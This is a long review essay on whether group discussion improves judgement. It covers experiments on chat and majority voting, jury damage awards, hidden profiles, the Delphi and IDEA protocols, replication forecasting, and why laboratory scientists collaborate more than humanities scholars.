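Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, had 250 students judge whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. Some were claims by politicians that a fact-checking organisation had rated. Groups of five, reshuffled for every statement, decided by majority vote, either immediately or after up to three minutes of typed chat. Chat raised the share of correct group verdicts from 53 to 60 per cent, but the effect varied greatly with the statement's difficulty. Burdea and Woon classed a statement as easy if more than 60 per cent of the students' private beliefs favoured the correct answer beforehand, and as hard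 if fewer than 40 per cent did.

| Statements | Individual votes correct, no chat | Group verdicts correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, chat | Group verdicts correct, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

The results without chat are close to what Condorcet's theorem predicts. Five independent voters who are each right 77 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 92 per cent of the time, and five who are each right 33 per cent of the time do so 20 per cent of the time. With chat, the group's verdict was about as accurate as one member's vote. Individual votes had become more accurate, but members tended to be right or wrong together, so taking a majority of five votes added almost no accuracy. On hard statements this helped the group, because a majority of independent votes would usually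 have been wrong. On easy statements it lowered the group's accuracy by more than the improvement in individual votes raised it.

Burdea and Woon call the comparison by difficulty exploratory because they could sort the statements only after they had the students' initial beliefs. The sorting also required knowing the answers. A panel without an answer key cannot tell whether most people start out right on its question, so it can't use this result to decide whether to discuss it.

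In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues found a larger benefit from combining several discussions. At a public event, a speaker asked 5,180 people eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds for each. People then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answering twice accounts for little of this improvement, because on the questions nobody had discussed, averaging the second answers reduced the error by less than 3 per cent.

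Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together and moved the groups' answers further apart, as in the invented example of the two grant panels. The combined answer still became more accurate, because discussion also reduced the groups' bias, their shared error in one direction. Averaging several groups' answers reduces scatter but not shared bias. Suppose that before discussion the groups' averages are 10 units too low on average, with a variance of 25, and that after it they are 5 too low, with a variance of 100. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance divided by the number of groups. This is 125 for one group both before and after discussion, but for the average of four groups it falls from about 106 to 50.

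One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent first answers, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion improved accuracy only with three or more groups. Most institutions convene a single panel, and these figures suggest that a single panel that has to agree on an answer would be no more accurate than the average of its members' independent answers.

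Keeping the groups separate also mattered. Navajas and colleagues found that the average of the revised answers of five people, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of every first answer in the auditorium. Levine and Smith describe a similar effect in experiments where people search for good solutions and see one another's results. When many solutions look reasonable, too much communication can lead everyone to settle on the first fairly good one, even though they can see exactly how good each solution is.

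It is less clear how one minute of talk reduced the bias. Navajas and colleagues tried seven simple rules, such as taking the median or giving more weight to confident members, and the real groups did better than all of them. In a follow-up with 100 people in a laboratory, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 on average as a description of how they had agreed, though they may have overstated how much they reasoned. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, finds the result compelling but notes that a minute is a short time for five people to discuss anything, and would like another team to replicate it.

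Both experiments used only trivia and general knowledge questions, as noted in a commentary published by the radio station WBGO (2018). Someone guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower can compare it with a familiar building, and the others will accept the comparison as relevant and can correct the arithmetic. People who disagree about whether a novel is ironic have fewer comparisons that both sides accept.

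### Why majorities carry judgemental questions

When nobody can demonstrate that an answer is correct, larger factions usually win. Levine and Smith give four possible reasons. A larger faction has more arguments and more speaking time. It can also do more to reward or punish other members socially. People in the minority may begin to doubt their own judgement. And a group that wants to finish can do so sooner by converting two people than four. Only the first reason relates to the merits of the case, and even then a larger faction may have more arguments only because it has more people looking for them.

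In *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, Kaplan and Miller (1987) gave groups either an intellective or a judgemental issue and required either a unanimous or a majority decision. They sorted what members said into informational influence, which works through facts and arguments about the issue, and normative influence, which works through other people's preferences and the group's unspoken norms. Groups discussing intellective issues used more informational than normative influence, while groups discussing judgemental issues did the reverse. This contrast was stronger when the decision had to be unanimous. Preferences also shifted most when groups discussed a judgemental issue under a unanimity rule.

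When members mainly appeal to what most of them think, discussion adds little to a silent vote, which already counts their opinions. Kaplan and Miller's result also suggests that, contrary to a common view, a unanimity rule does not always make a panel listen to its dissenters. Stasson found that people in groups required to be unanimous were more likely to get the arithmetic right than people in groups that needed only a majority, but the rule made no difference to the gambles. Requiring unanimity seems to help most when a dissenter can show that an answer is correct, while on judgemental issues it may mainly prolong the pressure on the dissenter.

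### Juries, dollars and polarisation

Mock juries that set punitive damages are the closest laboratory equivalent of a panel without an agreed scale. Punitive damages are money a defendant must pay as punishment, on top of compensation. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) compared the judgements of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service before deliberation with the verdicts they reached in more than 500 mock juries.

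Jurors' individual awards were already erratic, and deliberation made them more so. Juries also tended to award more than their median member had favoured beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. For example, a juror can always say that a rich company wouldn't notice a smaller sum, and an equally forceful reply is harder to find. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a later book on some twenty experiments with mock jurors and juries. The book's main findings include the same increase in the size and variability of awards after deliberation.

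When jurors rated on a scale how severely to punish, discussion moved high ratings up and low ratings down. This is group polarisation, the tendency of a group to end up further in the direction its members already favoured. It could happen because members who lean the same way give one another new arguments for that side, or because they move further towards what they now see the group prefers. These two mechanisms correspond to the two kinds of influence that Kaplan and Miller distinguished.

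Whether polarisation makes panels less consistent with each other depends on where they start. Suppose two juries rate a shocking case on a scale from 0 to 8, and both start at 6 and finish at 7. They still agree, and the case now stands out more clearly from minor ones. On a borderline case, one jury may start at 3.5 and the other at 4.5. If each then moves a point away from the middle, they finish at 2.5 and 5.5, and the gap grows from 1 to 3. Discussion therefore harms reliability most in close cases, where people are most inclined to think it is needed.

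The jurors in these experiments shared moral intuitions about how badly the defendants had behaved, as Feigenson notes, but their dollar awards were unpredictable. Two jurors may both think a company acted outrageously but have no common idea of how much it should pay. Discussion can reveal their agreement about the conduct, but whoever argues best for a figure may still decide the amount. Reviewers have the same difficulty turning an opinion of a project into a score, though a scale with a fixed top and bottom limits how far their scores can spread.

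### Hidden profiles

Groups can also go wrong because of what their members never mention or never take seriously. Experimenters study this with hidden profiles, in which the group has the facts to identify the best option but no member can do so alone. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. Four facts favour Brown, and all three people know them. Six facts favour Adams, but each person knows only a different two. Each person therefore sees Brown ahead by four facts to two, although Adams leads by six to four when they pool what they know.

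In an experiment by Stasser and Titus that Collins describes, groups chose a student government president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the information was divided so that members' own facts favoured a weaker candidate, groups rarely chose the best one. The designers set the correct answer by deciding how the facts add up, and a member who thinks one candidate's single strength outweighs several of another's isn't obviously mistaken. But the high figure for fully informed groups suggests that most people would weigh the facts much as the designers did.

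Chance explains part of the failure. If each of three members has a 40 per cent probability of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know will come up 78 per cent of the time, and a fact only one of them knows will come up 40 per cent of the time. But Levine and Smith note that once somebody has mentioned a fact, groups are more likely to repeat it if it is shared than if it is unshared. Other members can confirm shared facts, which makes the facts seem more trustworthy and the people who mention them seem more competent.

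Exchanging every fact doesn't solve the problem, as an experiment in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation* (Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) illustrates. The researchers asked 120 students, in sessions of four, to choose between two applicants for a travel agency job. Each student read an information sheet and stated a preference, then received three more sheets, supposedly from the others in the session, to read before a discussion. Nine of the twelve new facts on these sheets went against the student's preference, so the full set of facts always favoured the other applicant. The students then made a final decision without holding the discussion.

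Before the new sheets arrived, some students were falsely told that two of the other three agreed with them, some were falsely told that all three disagreed, and some were told nothing about the others' preferences. Students who thought they were in the majority were more biased towards new facts that supported their preference, and less likely to identify the better applicant, than students who thought they were in the minority. Rothmund and colleagues also told half the students that one applicant was demonstrably better, and the other half that nobody could demonstrate this. Telling students that one applicant was demonstrably better reduced the bias, but only among those who knew nothing about the others' preferences.

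Panels often begin by asking members to announce their verdicts, and this experiment suggests that doing so can affect how they judge later evidence. In a discussion of a conceptual question, the shared information is usually the famous arguments, and the unshared information is objections that only one member has read or thought of. According to Levine and Smith, groups are less likely to neglect unshared information when members are told who is an expert on what, when the leader repeats points that only one person has raised, and when the discussion runs longer. Presenting the task as one with a demonstrable answer also helps, but a group cannot honestly present a conceptual question that way.

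### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have made an influential case for discussion. According to their argumentative theory, human reasoning evolved to help people justify themselves, persuade others and decide whether to believe what others tell them. They therefore expect people to be lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, because an advocate needs a case for only one side and can wait to hear objections before improving it. They expect the same people to be more demanding when they judge arguments from someone they disagree with, because they risk being misled.

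Mercier and Sperber argue that a person who reasons alone mostly finds arguments for whatever came to mind first and, with nobody to criticise them, tends to become more confident in it. When people who disagree discuss a question, their biases become useful, because each person looks hard for arguments for their own side and scrutinises those for the other. This would also explain why groups polarise when everybody starts out on the same side, since nobody has a reason to object.

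However, the strongest results in favour of the theory come from tasks with provable answers, such as the Wason task. There, a demanding critic will eventually accept a correct argument because they can check it. Without such a check, demanding criticism is hard to distinguish from bias. The students in Rothmund and colleagues' experiment who resisted the new facts presumably thought they were assessing them properly. Kaplan and Miller's results add to the doubt, since people relied less on arguments when the issue was judgemental.

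The objection doesn't refute the theory. The students in Burdea and Woon's experiment could not prove anything to each other in three minutes of chat, yet talking doubled the accuracy of group verdicts on the statements that misled most people. In the transcripts, students shared related facts, raised doubts and reasoned together, especially on the difficult statements. Still, each statement was true or false for reasons that everyone would have accepted if they had known them. People arguing about free will may disagree about what would count as such a reason.

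A better reply is that people can expose bad arguments even where they can't prove conclusions. Suppose a panel member says an AI model must be deceptive because it lied about its identity, and another points to the line in the transcript where the user asked it to play a spy. Whether the first member's argument fails is a question that meets all four of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, although whether the model is deceptive is not. Cooper and colleagues give a similar example, the objection to utilitarianism from infinite cases. The card game provides some experimental support, since groups were as good as the best solo players at rejecting what the evidence ruled out.

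This reply supports the claim that discussion leaves a panel with better reasons. It gives much less support to the claim that the panel's verdict is more likely to be true, because refuting a bad argument for a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Panels may also examine a minority's arguments more closely than the majority's, in which case the majority's mistakes will go uncorrected. In the card game, players could keep testing the remaining rules by turning over another card. A conceptual question may allow no further test, and several positions can survive all the panel's criticism. The panel then has to choose between them without being able to demonstrate which is right, and in the experiments, groups in that position usually followed the majority.

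## Structured discussion and the Delphi method

Structured discussion is meant to let group members correct one another's mistakes without spreading the mistakes they fail to catch. The organisers decide when members judge alone, what they tell one another and how to combine the final judgements. The best-known procedures are the Delphi method, the nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol. All three collect private judgements before and after members exchange reasons, and they differ mainly in how that exchange takes place.

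### Who sees what, and when

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and the 1950s. Panel members never meet and do not know who gave which answer. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version. Members first list the issues they think important, and a facilitator turns their lists into a questionnaire. Each member answers it privately with numbers, such as the year by which they expect some event. The facilitator then sends everyone the median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Members answer again, and the facilitator may ask those whose answers fall outside the quartiles to give their reasons, still anonymously. The rounds continue until the answers stabilise, and the mean or median of the final answers becomes the panel's judgement.

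Anonymity is meant to prevent deference and intimidation. A student on a Delphi panel can't tell which answer is the professor's, so she has to judge each one on its merits. Repeated rounds let members change their minds without losing face. The facilitator's summary gives quiet members the same weight as talkative ones. The facilitator averages the final answers, so the process can end without anyone giving in.

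The nominal group technique, which Van de Ven and Delbecq developed in the early 1970s, adds private work before and after a face-to-face meeting. Members first write down their estimates alone, so that everyone has a view before hearing anyone else's. In the meeting, they can ask what a colleague meant and get an immediate answer. They then separate and write down new estimates, which the organiser averages. A member who lost the argument without being convinced can keep her original answer. But she knows who said what, and Rowe and Wright suspect that the most vocal or eloquent members may still have too much influence.

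The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi process whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe how groups of four to seven use it with a facilitator:

1. Investigate: each member studies the material alone and gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, with reasons. The bounds are meant to reduce overconfidence by making members think about how they could be wrong.
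2. Discuss: members see all the estimates and reasons and question one another about them. This step is meant to clear up misunderstandings and bring out counterarguments.
3. Estimate: each member privately gives a second set of numbers, so nobody has to conform in public.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, without asking the group to agree.

### One judgement through the IDEA protocol

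In a hypothetical example, five people judge whether a published finding would replicate, that is, whether a new study using the same method would find the same effect. The original study had 40 participants and found that shoppers spend more when a shop plays slow music. Each cell in the table gives a lower bound, best estimate and upper bound for the probability of replication, in per cent.

| Member | First estimate | Reason | Second estimate |
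|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50, 70, 85 | The effect is large | 25, 45, 70 |
| Ben | 45, 65, 80 | He misread the sample as 400 | 20, 40, 60 |
| Carla | 40, 60, 75 | The explanation is plausible | 30, 50, 70 |
| Dev | 35, 55, 75 | Similar findings have held up | 15, 35, 60 |
| Eve | 5, 20, 40 | The researchers dropped a third of the shoppers without explanation | 10, 25, 45 |

The average best estimate starts at 54 per cent. In the discussion, Carla corrects Ben's misreading, and Eve shows the others the footnote about the missing shoppers. Eve raises her estimate a little because of Dev's point about similar findings. The second estimates average 39 per cent, so the group now predicts that the finding will not replicate. If the group had followed its initial majority, it would have predicted by four votes to one that the finding would replicate.

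Whether the discussion made the group's probability more accurate depends on whether a new study finds the effect. If the study does not find it, the discussion reduced the squared error from 0.29 to 0.15, and if it does, the discussion increased the error from 0.21 to 0.37.

The second estimates are private but no longer independent. Four members now rely on Eve's footnote, and if the researchers had a good reason for dropping those shoppers, all four have made the same mistake. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the usual ways of combining IDEA estimates still assume independent judgements.

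### Comparisons with meetings and averages

Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate judgements in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties.

The count of twelve to two is less decisive than it looks, because only five of the twelve studies reported a statistically significant improvement, and two of those may have analysed the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better on most items but not all, by a margin that could have been chance, or only under certain conditions. In one such study, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. In another, Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would.

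The content of the feedback also matters. In an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996, some forecasters saw the group's average between rounds, some saw other members' reasons without an average, and some saw no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. The others made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. A panel that exchanges only numbers, as in many laboratory versions of Delphi, can therefore converge without becoming more accurate.

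In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, eleven for each of the four methods in the title. The groups estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts whose final value depended on the right answer, and the last price counted as the group's estimate.

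| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 |

Delphi's average error was about a fifth smaller than that of ordinary meetings, but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only method that significantly improved on the average of its members' first estimates. Members of the nominal groups agreed on a group answer before writing their final private ones, which may have defeated the purpose of the private step. Graefe and Armstrong also chose questions on which the students probably all knew much the same things, so they had little to teach one another.

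The students' impressions were a poor guide to accuracy. They rated nominal groups the most cooperative and satisfying, and generally preferred meeting in person. Members of Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers. Members of ordinary meetings were the least confident.

### Predicting which findings replicate

The repliCATS project, based in Melbourne, used the IDEA protocol to judge thousands of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. To validate the method, Fraser and colleagues had five groups of five people assess 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. Counting a combined probability above 50 per cent as a prediction that a claim would replicate, the groups were right about 84 per cent of the claims. Earlier surveys and prediction markets had been right about 61 to 86 per cent of the claims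 in other sets. The chance that the groups gave a claim that replicated a higher probability than one that did not was 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Twenty-five claims are too few for a precise figure. If the groups were right about 21 of them, their long-run accuracy could plausibly be between about 65 and 94 per cent. Most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers, and Fraser and colleagues expected that some already knew some of the replication results, which were public. The study also had no comparison group using another method on the same claims. The 84 per cent accuracy therefore shows that people who used the procedure could predict replications, but not how much the discussion contributed.

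*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a harder test. IDEA groups predicted whether claims from early pandemic research would replicate, and the researchers then ran 29 new, high-powered replications. Experienced participants classified 61 per cent of the claims correctly and beginners 69 per cent, both well below 84 per cent. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

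Both repliCATS and a separate prediction-market project supplied judgements to SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its main results appeared in April 2026. The Population Association of America's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) summarises them by calling human experts "reasonably accurate" at forecasting replication. That description covers both people who traded contracts and people who discussed the claims, so it gives little evidence about discussion in particular.

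SCORE also showed that whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on how replication success is judged. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) compares thirteen ways of deciding whether a replication succeeded, which gave success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent, with a median of 49.3. A group's measured accuracy could therefore change even if its predictions stayed the same. However, a researcher can choose one criterion in advance and apply it to everyone's predictions.

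The Good Judgment Project provides more direct evidence about teamwork. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, its organisers randomly assigned volunteers to predict world events either alone or in online teams. Team members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning, but each entered their own probabilities. The teams were more accurate on average than people working alone. Random assignment makes it unlikely that better forecasters had chosen to join teams, though teams may have done better partly because their members worked harder. Forecasters also saw their scores as events unfolded, so they could learn which kinds of argument had misled them and whose judgement to trust.

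### Scoring the reasoning itself

Many panels produce a written analysis, which can't be averaged like a numerical estimate. The SWARM project at the University of Melbourne developed an online platform for groups of intelligence analysts who write such analyses. According to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, members write competing analyses of the same problem, comment on one another's drafts, revise them and vote for the best. The group then edits the winning draft into a final report. Members who don't write an analysis can still contribute by reviewing drafts or finding sources.

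Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues (2020), in *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, compared reports that professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports they wrote using their organisations' normal methods. The platform reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher for quality of reasoning. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, the average platform report was better than about 91 per cent of the ordinary ones. Discussion may have produced only part of this gain, because the platform combined several changes, including more people, competing drafts, comments and a vote.

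The quality of a score for reasoning also depends on the raters. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) asked fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities to use the official American standards for intelligence analysis to score 64 reports written during early tests of the platform. Before scoring, the raters spent two hours learning to apply the standards. They marked sample reports alone, discussed them in threes until they agreed, and then settled remaining differences as a whole group. By the end they seemed to share an understanding of the standards.

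When the raters then scored the 64 reports separately, a single rater's reliability was only 0.37. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Marcoci and colleagues did not measure reliability before the training, so the discussion may have helped somewhat. But raters who had agreed in training still scored reports differently on their own, and averaging improved reliability more than training individual raters did. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, a post by the Melbourne researchers, adds that there is little information on whether the official scale measures good reasoning.

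*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested whether arguments that people judge to be better justified come with more accurate answers. The study used 279 written arguments from SWARM teams about problems with known solutions, including logic puzzles, probability problems and the location of a photograph. Judges saw a problem with two teams' arguments and chose the better-justified one, without being told which team's answer was more accurate. Guessing would pick the argument for the more accurate answer 50 per cent of the time. Online workers chose it 62 per cent of the time, and people with expertise in logic and critical thinking chose it 74 per cent of the time.

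### Do the benefits carry over?

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers researchers already had or later obtained, but organisers also use the same procedures on questions that nobody expects to answer soon. Researchers have used Delphi on arguments about AI safety, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the IDEA protocol to experts' estimates of the quantities in a risk model.

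The case for applying findings from forecasting panels to questions such as free will is that neither kind of group has access to the answer when it makes its judgement. Researchers can score a March election forecast after the election, but the result can't have affected the discussion in March. If private first estimates stopped a forecaster from deferring to the chairperson, they should do the same in a philosophy seminar.

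Structure might help more on conceptual questions. Kaplan and Miller found that groups relied more on social pressure when the issue had no demonstrable answer, and anonymity and private voting are designed to reduce that pressure. Graefe and Armstrong expect ordinary meetings to do worse on problems that involve values, emotions and uncertainty, and in organisations with a hierarchy, which their student groups lacked.

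There is also some evidence that the quality of a person's reasoning can indicate how accurate their judgements are. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that participants in the repliCATS validation study who considered a wider range of reasons made more accurate predictions. A panel that cannot check its answers could still observe which members consider many reasons and give their judgements more weight.

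The opposing argument is that checkable and conceptual questions differ in ways that affect the discussion itself. People who predict replications have learned from earlier results roughly how often replications fail and that small samples are a warning sign. When Eve points out the missing shoppers, the others accept that this counts against the finding. Philosophers have no record of how often intuitions about free will turned out to be right, so a panel cannot know whether the kind of argument that persuades its members usually misleads.

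The same gap makes it hard to choose and weight the experts. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* reports that organisers of IDEA panels most often weight members by their scores on test questions with known answers, and that suitable questions are hard to find even in technical fields. For a conceptual question, the test would have to cover something else, such as logic or the history of the debate, and nobody could check whether people who did well on it were better judges of the question. Weighting members by the breadth of their reasoning has the same problem, because researchers needed an answer key to find that breadth is connected with accuracy.

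Results do not reliably carry over even from one kind of checkable question to another. Rowe and Wright cite an experiment in which Delphi was more accurate than an ordinary meeting on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts. It is therefore unsafe to assume that Delphi's advantage extends to questions without answers, which differ even more from almanac questions than forecasts do.

The experiment with SWARM arguments comes closest to bridging the gap, because the judges assessed reasoning and the researchers knew the correct answers independently. But most of the problems contained all the information needed to solve them, so an expert in logic could work out a syllogism herself and then prefer the argument that reached the same conclusion. Her success would be no evidence that she can recognise good reasoning about a question she cannot solve.

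Deference and silence occur in groups whatever the question, so it is reasonable to expect private estimates to reduce their effect on a verdict. The case that the verdict will be closer to the truth is weaker, because that also depends on whether the arguments that persuade people tend to be sound. Organisers could test part of this by giving the same conceptual case to several IDEA panels and several ordinary meetings, then comparing how closely verdicts agree within each format and how many groups in each format catch a planted flaw.

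Panel members may still disagree even when the process is well run. Rowe and Wright advise against adding Delphi rounds to force a consensus when members have fundamental reasons for their different answers. On a conceptual question, this will often be the case after two or three rounds. Averaging the final numbers would then hide where members differ and why, which is the most useful thing the panel has learned.

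## Teamwork in the humanities and in the laboratory

Laboratory scientists nearly always publish in teams, while philosophers and literary scholars still do much of their work alone. This fits the view that collaboration helps mainly where people can check each other's results. But laboratories also have more money, costlier equipment and different rules about credit, any of which could also explain the difference.

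### Who publishes together

Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper in the Web of Science, a large index of academic journals, rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Social scientists wrote 17.5 per cent of their papers in teams at the start of this period and 51.5 per cent at the end. Even mathematicians, who need little equipment, increased their share of team-written papers from 19 to 57 per cent. In the arts and humanities, single authors still wrote over 90 per cent of papers, although average team size had grown in 24 of the 27 subfields.

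Teams have grown further since then. According to *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025), the average number of authors per publication across several fields rose from about four in 1991 to about eight in 2024. The median rose only from three to five, so a minority of papers with very long author lists accounts for much of the increase. *The Globalization of Science* (2024) finds that single authors wrote 55 per cent of humanities articles from the EU-28 countries in 2020 and 51 per cent of those from the United States. The older figures cover a different set of countries, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how far solo work has declined.

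Co-authorship rates can differ even between fields that deal with similar material. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) reports that about 99 per cent of recent papers at three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of computing that produced language models, have several authors. In library and information science the figure is about 80 per cent. Most papers on language processing had a single author in the early 1980s. Papers by teams became the norm in the 1990s, when the field was also adopting shared test sets that let anyone compare two systems, though the timing doesn't prove that one change caused the other.

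The trend towards teams may not last everywhere. On arXiv, an online archive used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, the share of single-author papers fell for years because the number of multi-author papers grew faster. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) describes a rise in that share in the latest data.

Author lists are a crude measure of discussion. Some listed authors contributed little, and a philosopher who publishes alone may have argued about every page with colleagues. Citations are not much better for judging whether teamwork improves research. Team papers in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the humanities, team papers were cited more in 23 of 27 subfields, or 18 excluding self-citations. But a paper with five authors has five people to present it at conferences,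 and teams may attract better-funded researchers, so we can't infer from these figures whether the authors' discussions made their conclusions more accurate.

### What a laboratory team shares

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina compared physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, with molecular biologists. The biologists mostly worked on their own projects at their own benches, but shared materials, techniques and a laboratory head. The physicists worked in collaborations so large that no member could do, or even check, all the work. Some built parts of the detector, others calibrated it or wrote software, and others analysed the data. In *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* (2023), Uygun Tunç cites the book as the most notable account in which the knower is the group rather than any one member.

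Physicists can divide the work like this because they can test the parts separately. To calibrate a detector, they measure a particle whose mass they already know. If the result is wrong, they correct the instrument before using it on anything new. Several groups may also analyse the same data separately, and if their results differ, they know that at least one group has made a mistake. A physicist who has never touched the detector therefore has better reasons to rely on its readings than the reputation of the people who built it.

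CERN can also compare the results of whole teams. In July 2012 two collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, announced that they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson. They had used different detectors and analysed their own data. ATLAS put the particle's mass at 126.0 GeV and CMS put it at 125.3 GeV, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6 GeV, so the results agreed within the margin of error. The two teams were not fully independent, because they shared an accelerator and much of the theory, but few grant panels or ethics committees are ever compared this strictly.

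### Whitley's task uncertainty

The sociologist Richard Whitley offered a general explanation of such differences in *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984). He compared fields by their task uncertainty, which has two parts. Technical uncertainty is high when researchers can't predict what their procedures will produce, or when colleagues would interpret the same result differently. Strategic uncertainty is high when researchers disagree about which problems matter.

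Whitley also compared fields by how much their members depend on each other. Researchers depend on colleagues functionally when they have to use one another's results and procedures, and strategically when they have to convince one another that their problems are important. He expected high task uncertainty to go with low functional dependence. A chemist can use a published reaction as one step in making a new compound, because she knows what it produces and will find out quickly if it fails. A critic writing about *Hamlet* can't use a colleague's interpretation of the ghost in this way. She will accept it only if she shares the colleague's approach, and even then will want to reread the scene herself. Whitley called fields with high uncertainty and low dependence "fragmented adhocracies", and literary studies is a good example.

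The theory predicts how much researchers depend on one another's work, which co-authorship doesn't always reflect. Mathematicians in 1955 relied constantly on one another's theorems but wrote four fifths of their papers alone. A field can also have low uncertainty without having sound methods. If one professor controls the jobs and the journals, younger scholars may all adopt the same method, and their results will become predictable and easy to combine whether or not they are true.

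Whitley's account explains why a conceptual question is hard to divide up. A team can assign one member to measure the temperature and another the pressure. If it assigns one member to decide what "free" means and another to decide whether people are free, the second can't use the first one's answer without judging it for themselves. The members then have to discuss the whole question, and they lose the division of labour that makes laboratory teams so productive.

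### Why philosophers seldom collaborate

The philosopher Paul Thagard has tried to explain why scientists collaborate so much and philosophers so little. His *Collaborative Knowledge* (1994) introduced a symposium on the subject, and he published a full paper under the same title in 1997. The 1997 paper distinguishes four kinds of collaboration: between employer and employee, teacher and apprentice, colleagues with similar training, and colleagues with different training.

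Thagard assessed these by five standards from another philosopher, Alvin Goldman. Reliability is the share of the beliefs produced by a practice that are true. Power is the practice's ability to answer the questions people care about, and fecundity is the number of people who gain true beliefs from it. The other two are speed and efficiency (low cost). Thagard added a sixth, explanatory efficacy, for work whose main product is a theory that explains many facts.

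A collaboration can do well by one standard and badly by another. Apprentices speed up a project but make more mistakes, so the results will be less reliable if the teacher doesn't check their work. Colleagues with similar training can catch each other's errors, while those with different training can answer questions that none of them could answer alone, but must take some of each other's work on trust.

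One of Thagard's examples is the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Robin Warren, a pathologist, had noticed bacteria in samples of stomach tissue, and Barry Marshall, a physician, could study patients and try treatments. Neither was an expert in the other's work. But doctors could test the theory by giving patients antibiotics and seeing whether their ulcers came back, so the conclusion did not depend only on the two men's trust in each other.

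According to Thagard, collaboration is rare in philosophy because the field lacks a tradition of it and because much of the work is a priori, done without observation or experiment. The second reason can't be sufficient, because mathematics is also a priori, and by 2000 more than half of its papers had several authors. One difference from philosophy is that a mathematician can check a co-author's lemma and then build on it.

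The cost of equipment explains even less. Team size in mathematics, economics and sociology grew nearly as fast as in the laboratory sciences, though these fields don't need equipment as expensive as particle detectors. Funding may matter more, since many grants pay for assistants and joint projects. *The Globalization of Science* reports that international collaboration in the humanities is rare in most countries but more common in several European systems. Funding policy could be the reason. But the overall share of solo articles in the humanities is similar in the United States and Europe, which fund research differently.

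Credit is a more serious rival explanation, because philosophers who share authorship may get less recognition for the same work. Yet scientists share credit too, and a simple model shows how sharing can still benefit them. Suppose three researchers race to finish a ten-step project, and whoever finishes first gets all the credit. Each completes steps at random times, at the same average rate. If they work separately, each wins a third of the time. If two of them share every completed step, so that both can start the next one, they progress twice as fast and beat the third about 94 per cent of the time. After splitting the credit, each gets about 47 per cent of it on average, well above a third.

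The pair in this model gain because both can recognise when a step is complete. If they worked on free will, where no method is settled, one might say she had finished step three and the other might deny it. They would also have no agreed way to tell when the whole problem was solved, so they would have less incentive to solve it first.

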